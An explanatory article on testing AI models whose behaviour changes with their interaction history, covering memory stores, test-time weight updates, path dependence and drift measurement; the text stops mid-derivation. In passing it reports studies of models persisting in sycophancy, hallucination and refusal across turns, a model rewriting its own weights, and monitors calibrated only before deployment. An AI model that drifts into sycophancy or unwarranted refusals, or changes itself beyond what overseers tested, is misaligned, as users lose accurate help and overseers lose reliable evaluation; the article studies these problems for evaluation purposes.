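# Testing AI models whose behaviour depends on their interaction history

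## How a model's behaviour comes to depend on its history

A history-dependent AI model is one whose next output depends on what it has processed since its release, as well as on how its developer trained it. Most AI systems in everyday use have this property to some degree. A chatbot's answer to the tenth message in a conversation depends on the previous nine, and many chatbots carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Researchers are also building models that change some of their own internal numbers while they answer. History dependence makes testing harder because developers do most of their testing before anybody has used the model.

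Developers usually train a model, freeze it, test it and then release it. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that uses billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. During training, the developer adjusts these weights, first on a very large body of text and then with human feedback and similar methods, until the model behaves acceptably. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, the weights stay fixed after deployment, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them. The article's author thinks this is good for now, since malicious users could easily corrupt a model that learned from everybody's feedback.

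Once the weights are fixed, the developer tests the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the model to find inputs that cause harmful behaviour. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) describes current practice as running such tests on the version due for release and on a few variants of it, such as a copy without the training against harmful answers, or a copy that the testers have fine-tuned (trained a little further on a narrow set of examples). The variants broaden the testing, but each one is also a fixed model.

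All this works only if people use the same model that the developer tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues split this assumption in two, that a given input produces the same distribution of outputs at every time and that it does so for every user. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, described the appeal of this consistency in an interview that IBM published: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." He added that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users.

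The assumption has spread well beyond release tests. The monitors that watch a deployed model rely on it too, because developers calibrate them on results from before deployment. According to the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, many methods for alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) also assume a single static base model. Even continual learning, the study of models that learn from a changing stream of data, long shared part of the assumption. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's unstated premises that a model acquires its abilities in a dedicated training stage before deployment.

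### The state and the update rule

Pacchiardi and colleagues replace the fixed object with a state that moves. Let $z_t$ be the state after $t$ turns of interaction: everything the past has left behind that can affect the next output. A new input $x_{t+1}$ arrives, and the system draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on both:

$$y_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid z_t, x_{t+1})$$

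The environment responds with some feedback $r_{t+1}$, say a user's correction, or an error message from a program that the model has run. An update rule, call it $U$, then turns the old state and the new interaction into the new state:

$$z_{t+1} = U(z_t,\, x_{t+1},\, y_{t+1},\, r_{t+1})$$

The history is the whole ordered sequence of inputs, outputs and feedback. A fresh model is the release in its initial state $z_0$, and a used model is the same release in the state a particular history has produced. In a frozen system, $U$ returns the old state, so $z_t = z_0$ for all $t$ and the output distribution depends only on the input.

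A frozen model can give different answers to the same question, because language models usually pick each token partly at random. The distribution of its answers stays fixed, so a tester can estimate it by asking the question enough times. Once $z$ changes, asking the fresh model a thousand times still gives a good estimate of $p(\cdot \mid z_0, x)$, but it doesn't directly measure $p(\cdot \mid z_{500}, x)$.

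The equations leave out how the environment chooses the next input, but Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that this choice often depends on the model's last output. A user who gets a curt answer writes a different next message. An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, picks which tool to call and so determines what it reads next. Two copies of the same release can therefore come to behave differently after a chance difference in their first answers, and the order of the interactions may matter as well as their content.

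A state is hard to assess directly. It can contain millions of numbers, most of which correspond to no recognisable feature of behaviour, and two systems may have no state variables in common. Psychologists have a similar difficulty with people, so they describe a person by traits instead of by a full record of genes and experiences. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly describe an AI system by a behavioural profile, which summarises its capabilities and propensities in a given state. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning many steps ahead or assisting with chemical synthesis, and propensities are what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests or answering honestly. Benchmarks and red-teaming are ways of estimating this profile, and before release they estimate it at $z_0$.

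The profile deliberately leaves out parts of a system's state that are not traits. These include individual facts, such as a customer's billing record that the system picked up last week, and the tools and permissions that a particular deployment supplies. A used model could therefore match the fresh one on every capability and propensity in the profile and still be able to reveal the billing record.

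### Context, stored memory and changed weights

In the simplest case, the state is the conversation itself. A language model works from a context window, the text it can take into account at once, and an application such as ChatGPT puts the earlier turns of a conversation in that window along with the new message. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this in-context continual learning. The weights never change, the update rule is roughly "append the latest exchange", and the state returns to $z_0$ when the session ends. But sessions can be very long. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about two million tokens, or about 25 novels according to Transformer.

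The earlier turns can be treated as part of a longer input to an unchanged model. Moving the conversation from $z$ into $x$ makes the system count as frozen again. This doesn't make testing easier, because the tester must now cover whole conversations instead of single questions.

Storage-based continual learning adds a store that outlives the session, and ChatGPT's memory is the best-known case. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a new version of it called "dreaming". *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that it would go first to paying users in the United States and later to free users. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, a German article from the autumn, explains that the system does not keep every detail but condenses what seems relevant, such as preferences, running projects and recurring requirements, into summaries that it revises over time.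 Depending on the account, it also draws on files and connected apps. The update rule is therefore much more complicated than appending, since software now selects and rewords what will influence later answers. The weights still stay frozen, and Transformer compares the arrangement to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos notes on his skin.

The state here includes more than the summary a user can inspect. According to Kosmo, old chats remain when a user switches memory off, and the system can build new memories from them if the user switches it back on. To remove a piece of information, a user must also delete the source chats and files. ChatGPT also offers temporary chats that write nothing to memory but can read existing memories if the user allows it. Testers of used models will often want to read a state without changing it in this way.

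Parameter-based continual learning changes the weights after release. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a recent example, the "sleep" framework from Google Research, following Google's post of 27 October 2026. In the wake phase, the model answers as usual and stores new information in short-term components that change quickly. In the sleep phase, it takes no input. It activates dormant parameters, trains them to carry what the short-term components hold, and resets those components for reuse. Then it generates practice examples, filters them and trains on the ones that pass. After one sleep phase, the long-term weights differ from those the developer tested, although people still set the architecture and the training rules.

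Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude two kinds of weight change from their definition: fine-tuning that a user starts on purpose, and new versions from the developer. In both cases, someone decides to change the model and can test it again. A continually learning system changes without any such decision. One product may combine a long context, a memory store and changing weights, in which case $z$ contains all three.

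### How a model changes its weights while it answers

Fast weights are parameters that the model itself changes while it processes input, whereas slow weights change only during ordinary training. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) dates the idea to the 1980s. Its current form is test-time training, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines as updating weights during deployment in response to the current query or session.

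Titans, a family of models from Google Research, shows the cycle well. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, attach a small neural network $M$, the long-term memory, to a model with ordinary attention (the mechanism by which a language model looks back at earlier tokens). For each input the memory goes through these steps:

1. Read. Two matrices, fixed after training, turn the input $x_t$ into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The key works like a label and the value like the content filed under it.
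2. Compute the surprise. The memory tries to produce the value from the key, and the loss is its squared error, $\ell = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$. The gradient of this loss, which gives the direction and size of the correction each weight needs, is the surprise signal.
3. Change the weights. The new surprise, written $g_t$, joins a fading trace of earlier surprise, $S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t g_t$, and the memory becomes $M_t = (1-\alpha_t) M_{t-1} + S_t$. The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, controls forgetting.
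4. Answer. The model sends a query through the memory without altering it and combines the result with what attention supplies.

A memory $M$ made of a single number shows the effect. Suppose $M$ starts at 0, the key and value are both 1, and the step size is 0.25, ignoring forgetting and the trace. The error is 1 and the gradient is $-2$, so $M$ moves to 0.5. The query that returned 0 from the fresh memory now returns 0.5. On a second presentation, the pair is less surprising, so the gradient is only $-1$ and $M$ moves half as far, to 0.75.

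In Titans, the factors $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ depend on the input, so the incoming text controls how strongly the memory changes. An $\alpha_t$ close to 1 clears the memory. The trace $S_t$ is also part of the state. Two copies with identical memory weights but different traces will diverge at the next input, so a saved copy without the trace is incomplete.

Tandon and colleagues use no separate memory of keys and values. Their model keeps training at test time, predicting the next token and updating its weights to reduce the error. They introduce the method with a simplified model that has no attention and so predicts each token only from the one before it. Given $x_1$ and $x_2$, it must predict $x_3$. It first predicts $x_2$ from $x_1$, compares the prediction with the real $x_2$, and takes a gradient step, $W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$. The updated weights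 contain some information about $x_1$, and the model uses them to compute its answer, $f(x_T; W_T)$.

The full version attends to roughly the latest 8,000 tokens and updates its weights after every thousand. Only one kind of layer changes, and only in the last quarter of the network. Each changing layer sits next to a frozen one that protects what the model learned in training. In the 760-million-parameter version, about 88 million parameters change. The model also takes a training step on its own text after every thousand tokens it writes, so both the user's inputs and the model's outputs change the weights.

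During training, an outer loop runs the test-time updates on many sequences and adjusts the starting weights $W_0$ so that the model predicts well with the updates running. In the small attention-free model, test-time training without this preparation worked only slightly better than no memory at all. A tester who switches the updates off and examines $W_0$ as a static model is therefore testing a model that nobody designed to be used that way.

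At three billion parameters, test-time training matched full attention in predicting texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. It did badly at exact recall. In a test of retrieving a pass-key hidden in a 128,000-token text, full attention scored 0.99 and the test-time trained model scored 0.06. The weights hold only a compressed form of what the model has read, so an auditor cannot expect to recover a transcript from them.

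*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes such designs by how fast their parts update. In an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture for language models, attention adapts to every new token, while the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the trained knowledge, never change in use. The paper's model, Hope, has blocks that update at several speeds between these extremes. The faster blocks adapt quickly but soon lose information, and the slower ones keep it longer. A test run just after an interaction might therefore give a very different result from the same test a month later, when only the slow blocks retain anything of that interaction.

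Fast weights can be called "effective parameters" because in $f(x_T; W_T)$ they take the place of trained weights, and the model computes with them in the same way. The released file contains $W_0$, but anyone who questions a model after it has been used gets answers computed with $W_T$. The whole system is still one fixed function from histories to answers as long as the update rule doesn't change, which is a reason to say "effective" rather than "new". Context can play the same role. In linear attention, a simplified form of the standard mechanism, the keys and values of past tokens add up to a matrix, and the model multiplies each new query by that matrix as it would by a weight matrix.

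Changes to a model's weights do not necessarily last longer than its written notes. Chen and colleagues rank the ways a system improves in deployment by how long they last: revised outputs vanish with the episode, test-time updates last for a session, and changes to the memory, skills and instructions around the model accumulate indefinitely. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a later design in the Titans line, reports that such a model typically keeps nothing it has learned once its memory is cleared, and so prefers the term "test time memorization". This fits poorly with the scheme of Pacchiardi and colleagues, who count weight changes as persisting across sessions. A Titans model whose memory lasts one session changes its weights but loses what it learned when the session ends. Clearing the memory is optional, though, and Tandon and colleagues cite work on a robot controller that improved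 much more when it kept its updates instead of resetting. For a tester, when the state is reset probably matters more than whether it is stored in text or in weights.

### State for one user and state for everybody

A conversation's context normally belongs to one user. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a provider can keep stored memory and weight changes separate for each user or pool everyone's interactions into one system. ChatGPT's memory is separate for each user. Tandon and colleagues give the example of a shared chatbot that its provider retrains every hour on the latest news. The chatbot changes over time, but at any given moment it is the same for all users. The sleep framework would also produce shared state if Google ran it on a model that serves the public. Search Engine Journal discusses that possibility at length, in which the model's knowledge would update on a cycle that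 outsiders couldn't see.

Per-user and shared state pose different problems for testers. With per-user state, there may be as many states as users, and none is representative of the rest. With shared state, the provider has one current version to test and can in principle test it after every update. But a harmful change reaches all users at once, and one user's input can alter the answers another receives.

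### What is in use and what is still research

Context and stored memory are widely used. According to Kosmo, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 1.2 billion at the end of September 2026. The number with an accumulated memory is smaller, because memory features vary by plan, region and settings, but how much smaller is unknown.

As far as is publicly known, models that change their own weights during use exist only in research. Tandon and colleagues' largest model has three billion parameters, and they did not train it to follow instructions. The first Titans experiments used models of up to 760 million parameters, and *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, reports that the lack of code and several vague design choices made the original results hard to reproduce. The newest example, from November 2026, is a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly, in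 a paper covered by the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not add up. The three smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

Some people expected faster progress. Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning during 2026. However, Chen and colleagues caution that outsiders know what the leading companies do internally only from what those companies publish.

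### Two copies of one release

Suppose a hospital and a school each use a copy of the same model for six months, with memory that persists across sessions. The hospital's staff correct their copy towards short, numerical answers and let it record that its readers are clinicians. The teachers correct theirs towards simple words and caution with children. Someone then asks both copies how much paracetamol is too much. The hospital copy might give a threshold by body weight, and the school copy might tell the child to fetch an adult. Before release, the developer had asked the fresh model the same question and recorded an answer different from both.

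If the copies were frozen, the release test would describe both of them. If they carried only the context of the current session, it would describe each copy at the start of every session, but less reliably as the session went on. With lasting memory or lasting weight changes, the test strictly describes neither copy, because the developer measured $p(\cdot \mid z_0, x)$ and the copies are now in states $z_H$ and $z_S$. The measurement is still correct for the model it was made on, and it must be some evidence about the copies, since they share most or all of that model's weights. A later section discusses how much evidence it provides.

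The copies may also differ from the released model in ways no user asked for. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical system that learns from empathetic dialogues and, as a side effect, gets worse at reasoning about patient privacy. Months could pass before a question reveals the problem.

If the developer pooled what both copies had learned into one updated model, the hospital and the school would again be using the same model, now shaped by both of their histories. A test of that model would apply to the version both were using that day, while the release test would still apply to the version they had started with six months earlier.

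## Path dependence: when the order of past interactions matters

The hospital's copy and the school's copy came to differ because their users asked for different things. Two copies can also come to differ if they process the same interactions in a different order. This is called path dependence. If a model is path-dependent, a tester can't determine its state from the interactions it has processed without also knowing their order.

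The term comes from economics and economic history, where its meaning is broader. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, traces it to the idea that a small early advantage or a few random shocks can alter the course of history. He adds that the term now covers almost any process with increasing returns, in which each step in one direction makes the next step that way more attractive. A definition for testing can be much narrower. Write $U_a(z)$ for the state that the update rule produces from state $z$ after interaction $a$. A model is path dependent if it can reach some state $z$ from which two interactions $a$ and $b$ give

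$$U_b(U_a(z)) \neq U_a(U_b(z))$$

Checking pairs of interactions is enough to tell whether order matters, because any reordering of a long history can be made by repeatedly swapping neighbours. If the update rule involves chance, the comparison is between the distributions of states that the two orders produce.

Testing whether order matters is complicated because each interaction includes the model's own output. If a tester sends a user's old messages to a fresh model in reverse order, the model writes new answers, so the two histories differ in content as well as order. To isolate the effect of order, the tester needs to replay the recorded answers too. Letting the model write new answers is closer to real use, but it mixes the effect of order with the effect of different outputs.

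Any model that keeps its conversation in a context window is path dependent in the strict sense, because swapping two paragraphs produces a different text. But a model can behave the same way in different states, so it is more useful to test whether changing the order also changes its behavioural profile.

### A memory made of one number

The one-number memory from the previous section is the smallest example. Each of its gradient steps moves the number $w$ halfway towards the incoming value $v$:

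$$w \leftarrow w + 0.5\,(v - w)$$

Suppose each input moves a stored number $w$ halfway from its current value to the input. If $w$ starts at 0, the inputs 1 and then 0 move it to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. The same inputs in the opposite order leave it at 0 and then move it to 0.5, so the final value is twice as large. Order matters because the latest input gets a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. In general, the final value after $a$ then $b$ differs by $(b-a)/4$ from the final value after $b$ then $a$, whatever the starting value.

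Under the purely additive rule $w \leftarrow w + 0.5v$, $w$ ends at 0.5 in both orders. A ratchet, which keeps the largest value it has received, also gives the same result in any order.

| Update rule | 1, then 0 | 0, then 1 | 1, then a long run of 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway: $w + 0.5(v-w)$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | returns towards 0 |
| Additive: $w + 0.5v$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | stays at 0.5 |
| Ratchet: $\max(w, v)$ | 1 | 1 | stays at 1 |

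These rules help separate path dependence from several things people confuse with it. One is dependence on content alone. The additive memory depends on its history, since three 1s leave a larger number than two, but a tester can work out its state from how often each input occurred, without knowing the order.

Random sampling can also look like path dependence, since chance differences in the answers can make two copies diverge even when they receive the same inputs in the same order. A tester who runs each order only once can't tell this apart from an effect of order. To show an effect of order, the tester has to run each order several times and find a larger difference between orders than between repeats of the same order.

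Path dependence is different from irreversibility, although social scientists often treat them together. *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (Pierson, 2000) connects path dependence with courses of action that are almost impossible to reverse. But the ratchet can never go back down, even though its state doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. The halfway memory does depend on order, yet a single input of $-0.25$ returns it from 0.25 to 0.

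A system shows hysteresis when its state does not return to its earlier value after its input does. The additive memory shows hysteresis because $w$ stays at 0.5 after the input has gone back to 0. In the halfway memory, the effect of the 1 gradually fades, so there is no hysteresis in the long run. Hysteresis and path dependence occur together in many physical systems. For example, if a thermostat turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 22, the heating may be on or off at 20, depending on whether the room was last below 18 or above 22.

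Finally, the users may have changed while the model stayed the same. People learn how to phrase requests and stop asking for things that failed before, so a frozen model could seem to improve over six months. A simple check is to give the users' later messages to the fresh model. If it does equally well on them, the change in users is enough to explain the improvement. Users and the model can also change together, because each responds to the other.

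### Why order matters: updates that do not commute

Two updates commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. Updates that add $0.5v$ to $w$ commute because the order of addition doesn't matter. Updates that move $w$ halfway towards $v$ do not, because the size of each move depends on where $w$ already is.

Gradient steps usually have the same problem. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on interaction $a$ at the current weights $W$, and let $H_a$ be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. A step on $a$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_a$, where $\eta$ is the step size. When the model then turns to $b$, the gradient it finds is no longer $g_b$ but roughly $g_b - \eta H_b g_a$. Working out both orders and subtracting leaves

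$$U_b(U_a(W)) - U_a(U_b(W)) \approx \eta^2\,(H_b g_a - H_a g_b)$$

For the one-number memory, $\eta = 0.25$, both second derivatives are 2, and $g_a = 2(w-a)$. The formula then gives $(b-a)/4$, the same difference as before.

The right-hand side is zero only in special cases, such as when $a$ and $b$ affect separate weights. Because of the factor $\eta^2$, a single swap has little effect when the steps are small, but a long history contains many possible swaps. *CoRE* (2026), a study of models that learn to outline brain lesions from one dataset after another, moved two difficult datasets to the front of the sequence. Methods that share a fixed pool of components were prone to severe forgetting of the early tasks, whereas methods that give each task its own parameters were largely unaffected. The study tried only one alternative order, but the result fits the formula. Giving each task its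 own parameters means that the model has to grow as new tasks arrive.

Some kinds of state don't depend on the order of past interactions, because of how they are computed. For example, the matrix in the simplest form of linear attention is a sum, which is the same whatever the order of its terms.

### Reordering what a model learns

The most direct experiments come from continual learning, where researchers can train on the same tasks in every possible order. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, did this with a model that predicts where road users will go, which a self-driving car needs to know. There were four tasks, one for each type of road layout: urban merges, highway merges, intersections and roundabouts. The team ran all 24 orders with four learning algorithms and three repeats, 288 runs in total. The repeats allowed them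 to separate order from chance. If $Z$ is the outcome of a run and $o$ the order of the tasks, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}_o[\operatorname{Var}(Z \mid o)] + \operatorname{Var}_o(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid o])$$

The first term is the variation between repeats of the same order, and the second is the variation that the order itself causes.

Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in both the error on each task just after learning it and the later change in error on earlier tasks. Which task came first accounted for 90% to 99% of that order effect. The urban merge data had 5,378 records, 10 to 25 times fewer than the other sets. A model that started with urban merge missed the true endpoint on that task by 21.5 metres on average, compared with 1.0 to 2.8 metres for models that started with another task. Without that first stage, order explained about a quarter of the variation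 in the error on newly learned tasks, and chance differences between repeats explained about half.

Most of the early damage had also gone after all four tasks, when the average error was 1.28 metres for models that had started with urban merges and about 1.5 metres for the rest. So the headline percentages mainly describe what happened before then, while someone testing a used model is more interested in its final state.

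Li and colleagues also show how chance can look like an effect of task order. Two sequences that differed only in their last two tasks produced exactly opposite rankings of the four algorithms, even after averaging over three repeats. They traced the reversal to random variation on the first task, which was the same in both sequences.

Different task orders can still lead to quite different end states. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) reports that final performance varied by between 2% and 22% across 50 random task sequences in each of several domains, depending on the method and the domain. Some of this spread may be ordinary variation between training runs, so it is probably best read as an upper estimate of the effect of order.

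### Changing the past of a conversation

Experiments on conversations more often change what the past contains than the order it came in. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) studied switching models in the middle of a conversation, as a product may do after an upgrade. In their switch-matrix test, one model wrote every answer except the last, and a second model wrote the last one. They tried every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. The baseline was the second model's score when it wrote every answer itself. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness in choosing tokens. The benchmarks fixed the user's side, so the conversations differed only in the earlier answers.

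CoQA, the first benchmark, consists of questions about a passage. The study used the first ten questions of each conversation and scored the last answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one. Of the 72 pairings of different models, 16 differed from the baseline at the 95% confidence level, compared with about four expected by chance. The largest drop was 0.045, when DeepSeek V3.2 took over from GPT-5-nano, and the largest gain was 0.042, when GPT-5-nano took over from Gemini 3 Flash. The second model could have checked the passage, which was still in the context, but Khraishi and colleagues think it sometimes treated the earlier answers as settled.

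The effects were larger on Multi-IF, where the user adds constraints on format and wording over three turns. Of the 72 pairings, 18 were significant, and the changes ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. But the score depends on the constraints accumulated over the whole conversation, so a strong first model can raise it by doing well on the early turns. The CoQA figures are therefore better evidence that the conversation history changed what the second model did.

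Khraishi and colleagues also fitted a simple model to the changes:

$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B + \epsilon_{A,B}$$

Here $\alpha_A$ is the influence of the model that wrote the past, and $\beta_B$ is the susceptibility of the model that continues it. These two terms explained 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. Influence scores were moderately correlated across the two benchmarks (about 0.6), but susceptibility scores were only weakly correlated (about 0.2). So a model's susceptibility on one task is a poor guide to its susceptibility on another.

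A model's earlier answers can also affect its later ones. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied hallucination (giving false facts), refusal, and sycophancy (going along with the user regardless of the facts). They simulated 100 conversations for each of three open models on each of six datasets, ordering the questions so that consecutive ones were on similar topics. They marked whether each answer showed the behaviour being studied. They then added the probability that a model showing the behaviour shows it again in its next answer to the probability that a model not showing it stays that way, and called the sum the trace. A trace of 1 means that whether the last answer showed the behaviour doesn't help predict whether the next one will, and a trace of 2 means that the model never switches.

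The average trace was 1.31. Refusal was the most persistent behaviour, with traces near 1.6. On one of the two refusal datasets, a model refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. Shuffling the topics lowered the average trace to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues describe the persistence as a geometric trap because the model's internal activations for refusing and not refusing are far apart, and the trace was higher where they were further apart. They acknowledge that this correlation doesn't establish a cause.

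Neighbouring questions in a coherent conversation resemble each other, so even a model with no memory would tend to treat them alike, and shuffling the topics would lower its trace too. This could explain part of the result. To test for a separate effect of the past, Simhi and colleagues held the question fixed on Llama 3.1 8B and compared conversations where the previous answer had or hadn't shown the behaviour. Adding up the probabilities they report gives traces of 1.03 to 1.20, with an average of about 1.10. The past did have an effect, but probably a much smaller one than 1.31 suggests, although that figure averages over three models.

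In another of their checks, the models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not have caused differences between answers. Even so, for between 9% and 33% of the questions that came up in several coherent conversations, the model showed the behaviour in one conversation but not in another. This shows that the history changed the answer, but not that order alone would have, because the conversations also differed in content. An experiment that shuffles an agent's stored memories, described in the section on saved states, comes closer to testing the effect of order.

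### Summaries, forgetting and nightly resets

Suppose an assistant keeps a one-page summary of its user and rewrites it after every session. In March the user mentions that she is vegetarian, and in June that she eats fish. The summary should then record that she eats fish. If the sessions had happened in the opposite order, it should record that she is vegetarian. This path dependence is appropriate because the order carries information. If the two sessions were about a tax return and a holiday, their order should make little difference. It may still make some, because the older session has been through one more rewrite and may have lost more detail.

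When an assistant keeps a page of notes on past chats, the order of those chats affects its later behaviour only through what is on the page. Two histories that produce the same page leave the assistant in the same state, so a tester who has the page doesn't need the history. This holds only if the assistant has deleted the old chats or never consults them, which isn't true of ChatGPT.

A model that forgets old items is also path dependent, because the order decides which items survive. If it keeps only the last two messages, it retains $b$ and $c$ after $a$, $b$, $c$, but $a$ and $b$ after $c$, $a$, $b$. The halfway memory forgets more gradually. Swapping a 1 and a 0 makes an immediate difference of 0.25, which shrinks to about 0.0002 after ten more inputs. Simhi and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations. In their fitted model, most combinations of AI model and dataset were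 within 0.01 of their long-run behaviour after about ten rounds.

By a stricter standard, a model that steadily forgets is not path dependent. A Stanford working paper that is also called *Path Dependence* describes random path-dependent processes as non-ergodic, which roughly means that the starting point or early events can permanently affect long-run behaviour. A steadily forgetting model that receives a stable mix of inputs has the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts. Both standards are useful to a tester, because the order test shows whether recent history matters and the ergodic standard shows whether a mistake from last year still affects the model. Different histories may also converge without any forgetting rule, as Ko and Geiping (2026) found in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* when copies of one model debated each other.

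However, an early answer may have lasting effects on the model's environment. If it led a user to delete a file or to stop asking about a subject, later inputs will be different even after the answer has left the model's state.

With a nightly reset, the model starts every morning in state $z_0$. Swapping all of Monday's conversations with all of Tuesday's doesn't affect its state on Wednesday, but swapping two of Wednesday's conversations may change how it behaves that afternoon. Moving a conversation from just before the reset to just after it also matters, because the reset is an update that doesn't commute with the others. An interaction followed by a reset leaves the model in $z_0$, while a reset followed by the same interaction leaves it in $U_a(z_0)$. If the reset clears everything, testers only have to consider histories of up to a day. If it clears the context but leaves a memory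 store or working files, these can hold history from as far back as the first day of use.

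## Drift: how far behaviour moves over long conversations

Drift is a measured change in a model's behaviour as its history grows. To measure it, a tester follows a conversation turn by turn and compares what the model does at each point with some reference. If $r$ is the reference and $d$ is a measure of distance, the drift after $t$ turns on an input $x$ is

$$d\big(p(\cdot \mid z_t, x),\, r\big)$$

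The evidence is mixed on whether drift accumulates, making a model behave worse the longer a conversation lasts. Results disagree partly because researchers make different choices of $r$.

### What to compare the model with

Suppose a user asks for a summary in three formal bullet points, then over the next few turns asks for a more conversational tone and a personal anecdote. By the sixth turn the model is writing a chatty paragraph. It has drifted a long way from its own first answer, but it may not have drifted at all relative to another model that reads the same conversation, because that model may have gone along with the same requests. A program that checks answers against the original instruction will report a violation, while a human judge may find nothing wrong because the user asked for every change.

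Each of these references has a weakness. In an ordinary conversation the question changes along with the history, so a different answer at turn 20 doesn't prove the model has changed since turn 1. An explicit instruction is easy to check, but the check covers only what the instruction mentions. A reference model can score any text, but it may share the faults of the model it is scoring. Human judgement is closest to what users care about, but judges disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians rating ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

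### Distance from a reference model

The most explicit case against steady decay comes from Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, who used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the reference. The test model and GPT-4.1 receive the same conversation so far, and each gives a probability to every possible next token. If $q_t$ is the test model's distribution at turn $t$ and $p_t$ is the reference's, the drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

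$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t) = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the test model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. It becomes large when the test model gives high probability to tokens that the reference gives almost none.

Dongre and colleagues model the change from one turn to the next as

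$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the systematic part of the change, $\eta_t$ is random noise of limited size, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction, such as reminding the model of its goal. If $g_t$ is positive when the divergence is low and negative when it is high, it acts as a restoring force that pulls the divergence towards a level $D^*$, where the expected change is zero. To estimate this level, they fit a straight line to the changes:

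$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \eta_t$$

Setting the average change to zero gives the equilibrium $D^* = -a/b$, which is 4 if $a = 2$ and $b = -0.5$. With these values, we would expect a model at 10 to move to 7 on the next turn, then to 5.5, and so on towards 4.

The study tested this in two settings. In the first, which resembled the bullet-point example, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, an academic tone, 100 to 200 words) while the user pushed increasingly hard for informality. In some runs, reminders at turns 3 and 6 restated the rules. The fitted values below use a scale that matches this task.

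| Model | $b$, no reminders | $D^*$, no reminders | $b$, reminders | $D^*$, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with itself | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

The second setting was τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The test models played the customer, each with a goal such as exchanging a keyboard, and the service agent's replies stayed fixed. Another OpenAI model, o1, scored each message from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the customer's profile, goal and situation. Without reminders, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns, averaging 5.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.8 for Qwen 2 7B and 6.9 for Llama 3.1 70B. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 cut these averages by 7.5%, 6.5% and 11.8% respectively, and raised the average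 scores o1 gave from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4.

The results again depended on the measure. With reminders, Llama 8B was the closest of the three to GPT-4.1, but the judge scored Llama 70B highest. Reminders also slightly lowered a measure of similarity in meaning for two of the three models, while the other two measures improved.

These results are decent evidence that divergence didn't grow much over the conversations tested. They are weaker evidence for a restoring force. Suppose there is no such force, and each $D_t$ is a constant average $m$ plus fresh random noise. An unusually high value will tend to be followed by a lower one, simply because most values are lower. The slope of the fitted line is then

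$$b = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(D_{t+1} - D_t,\; D_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(D_t)} = -1$$

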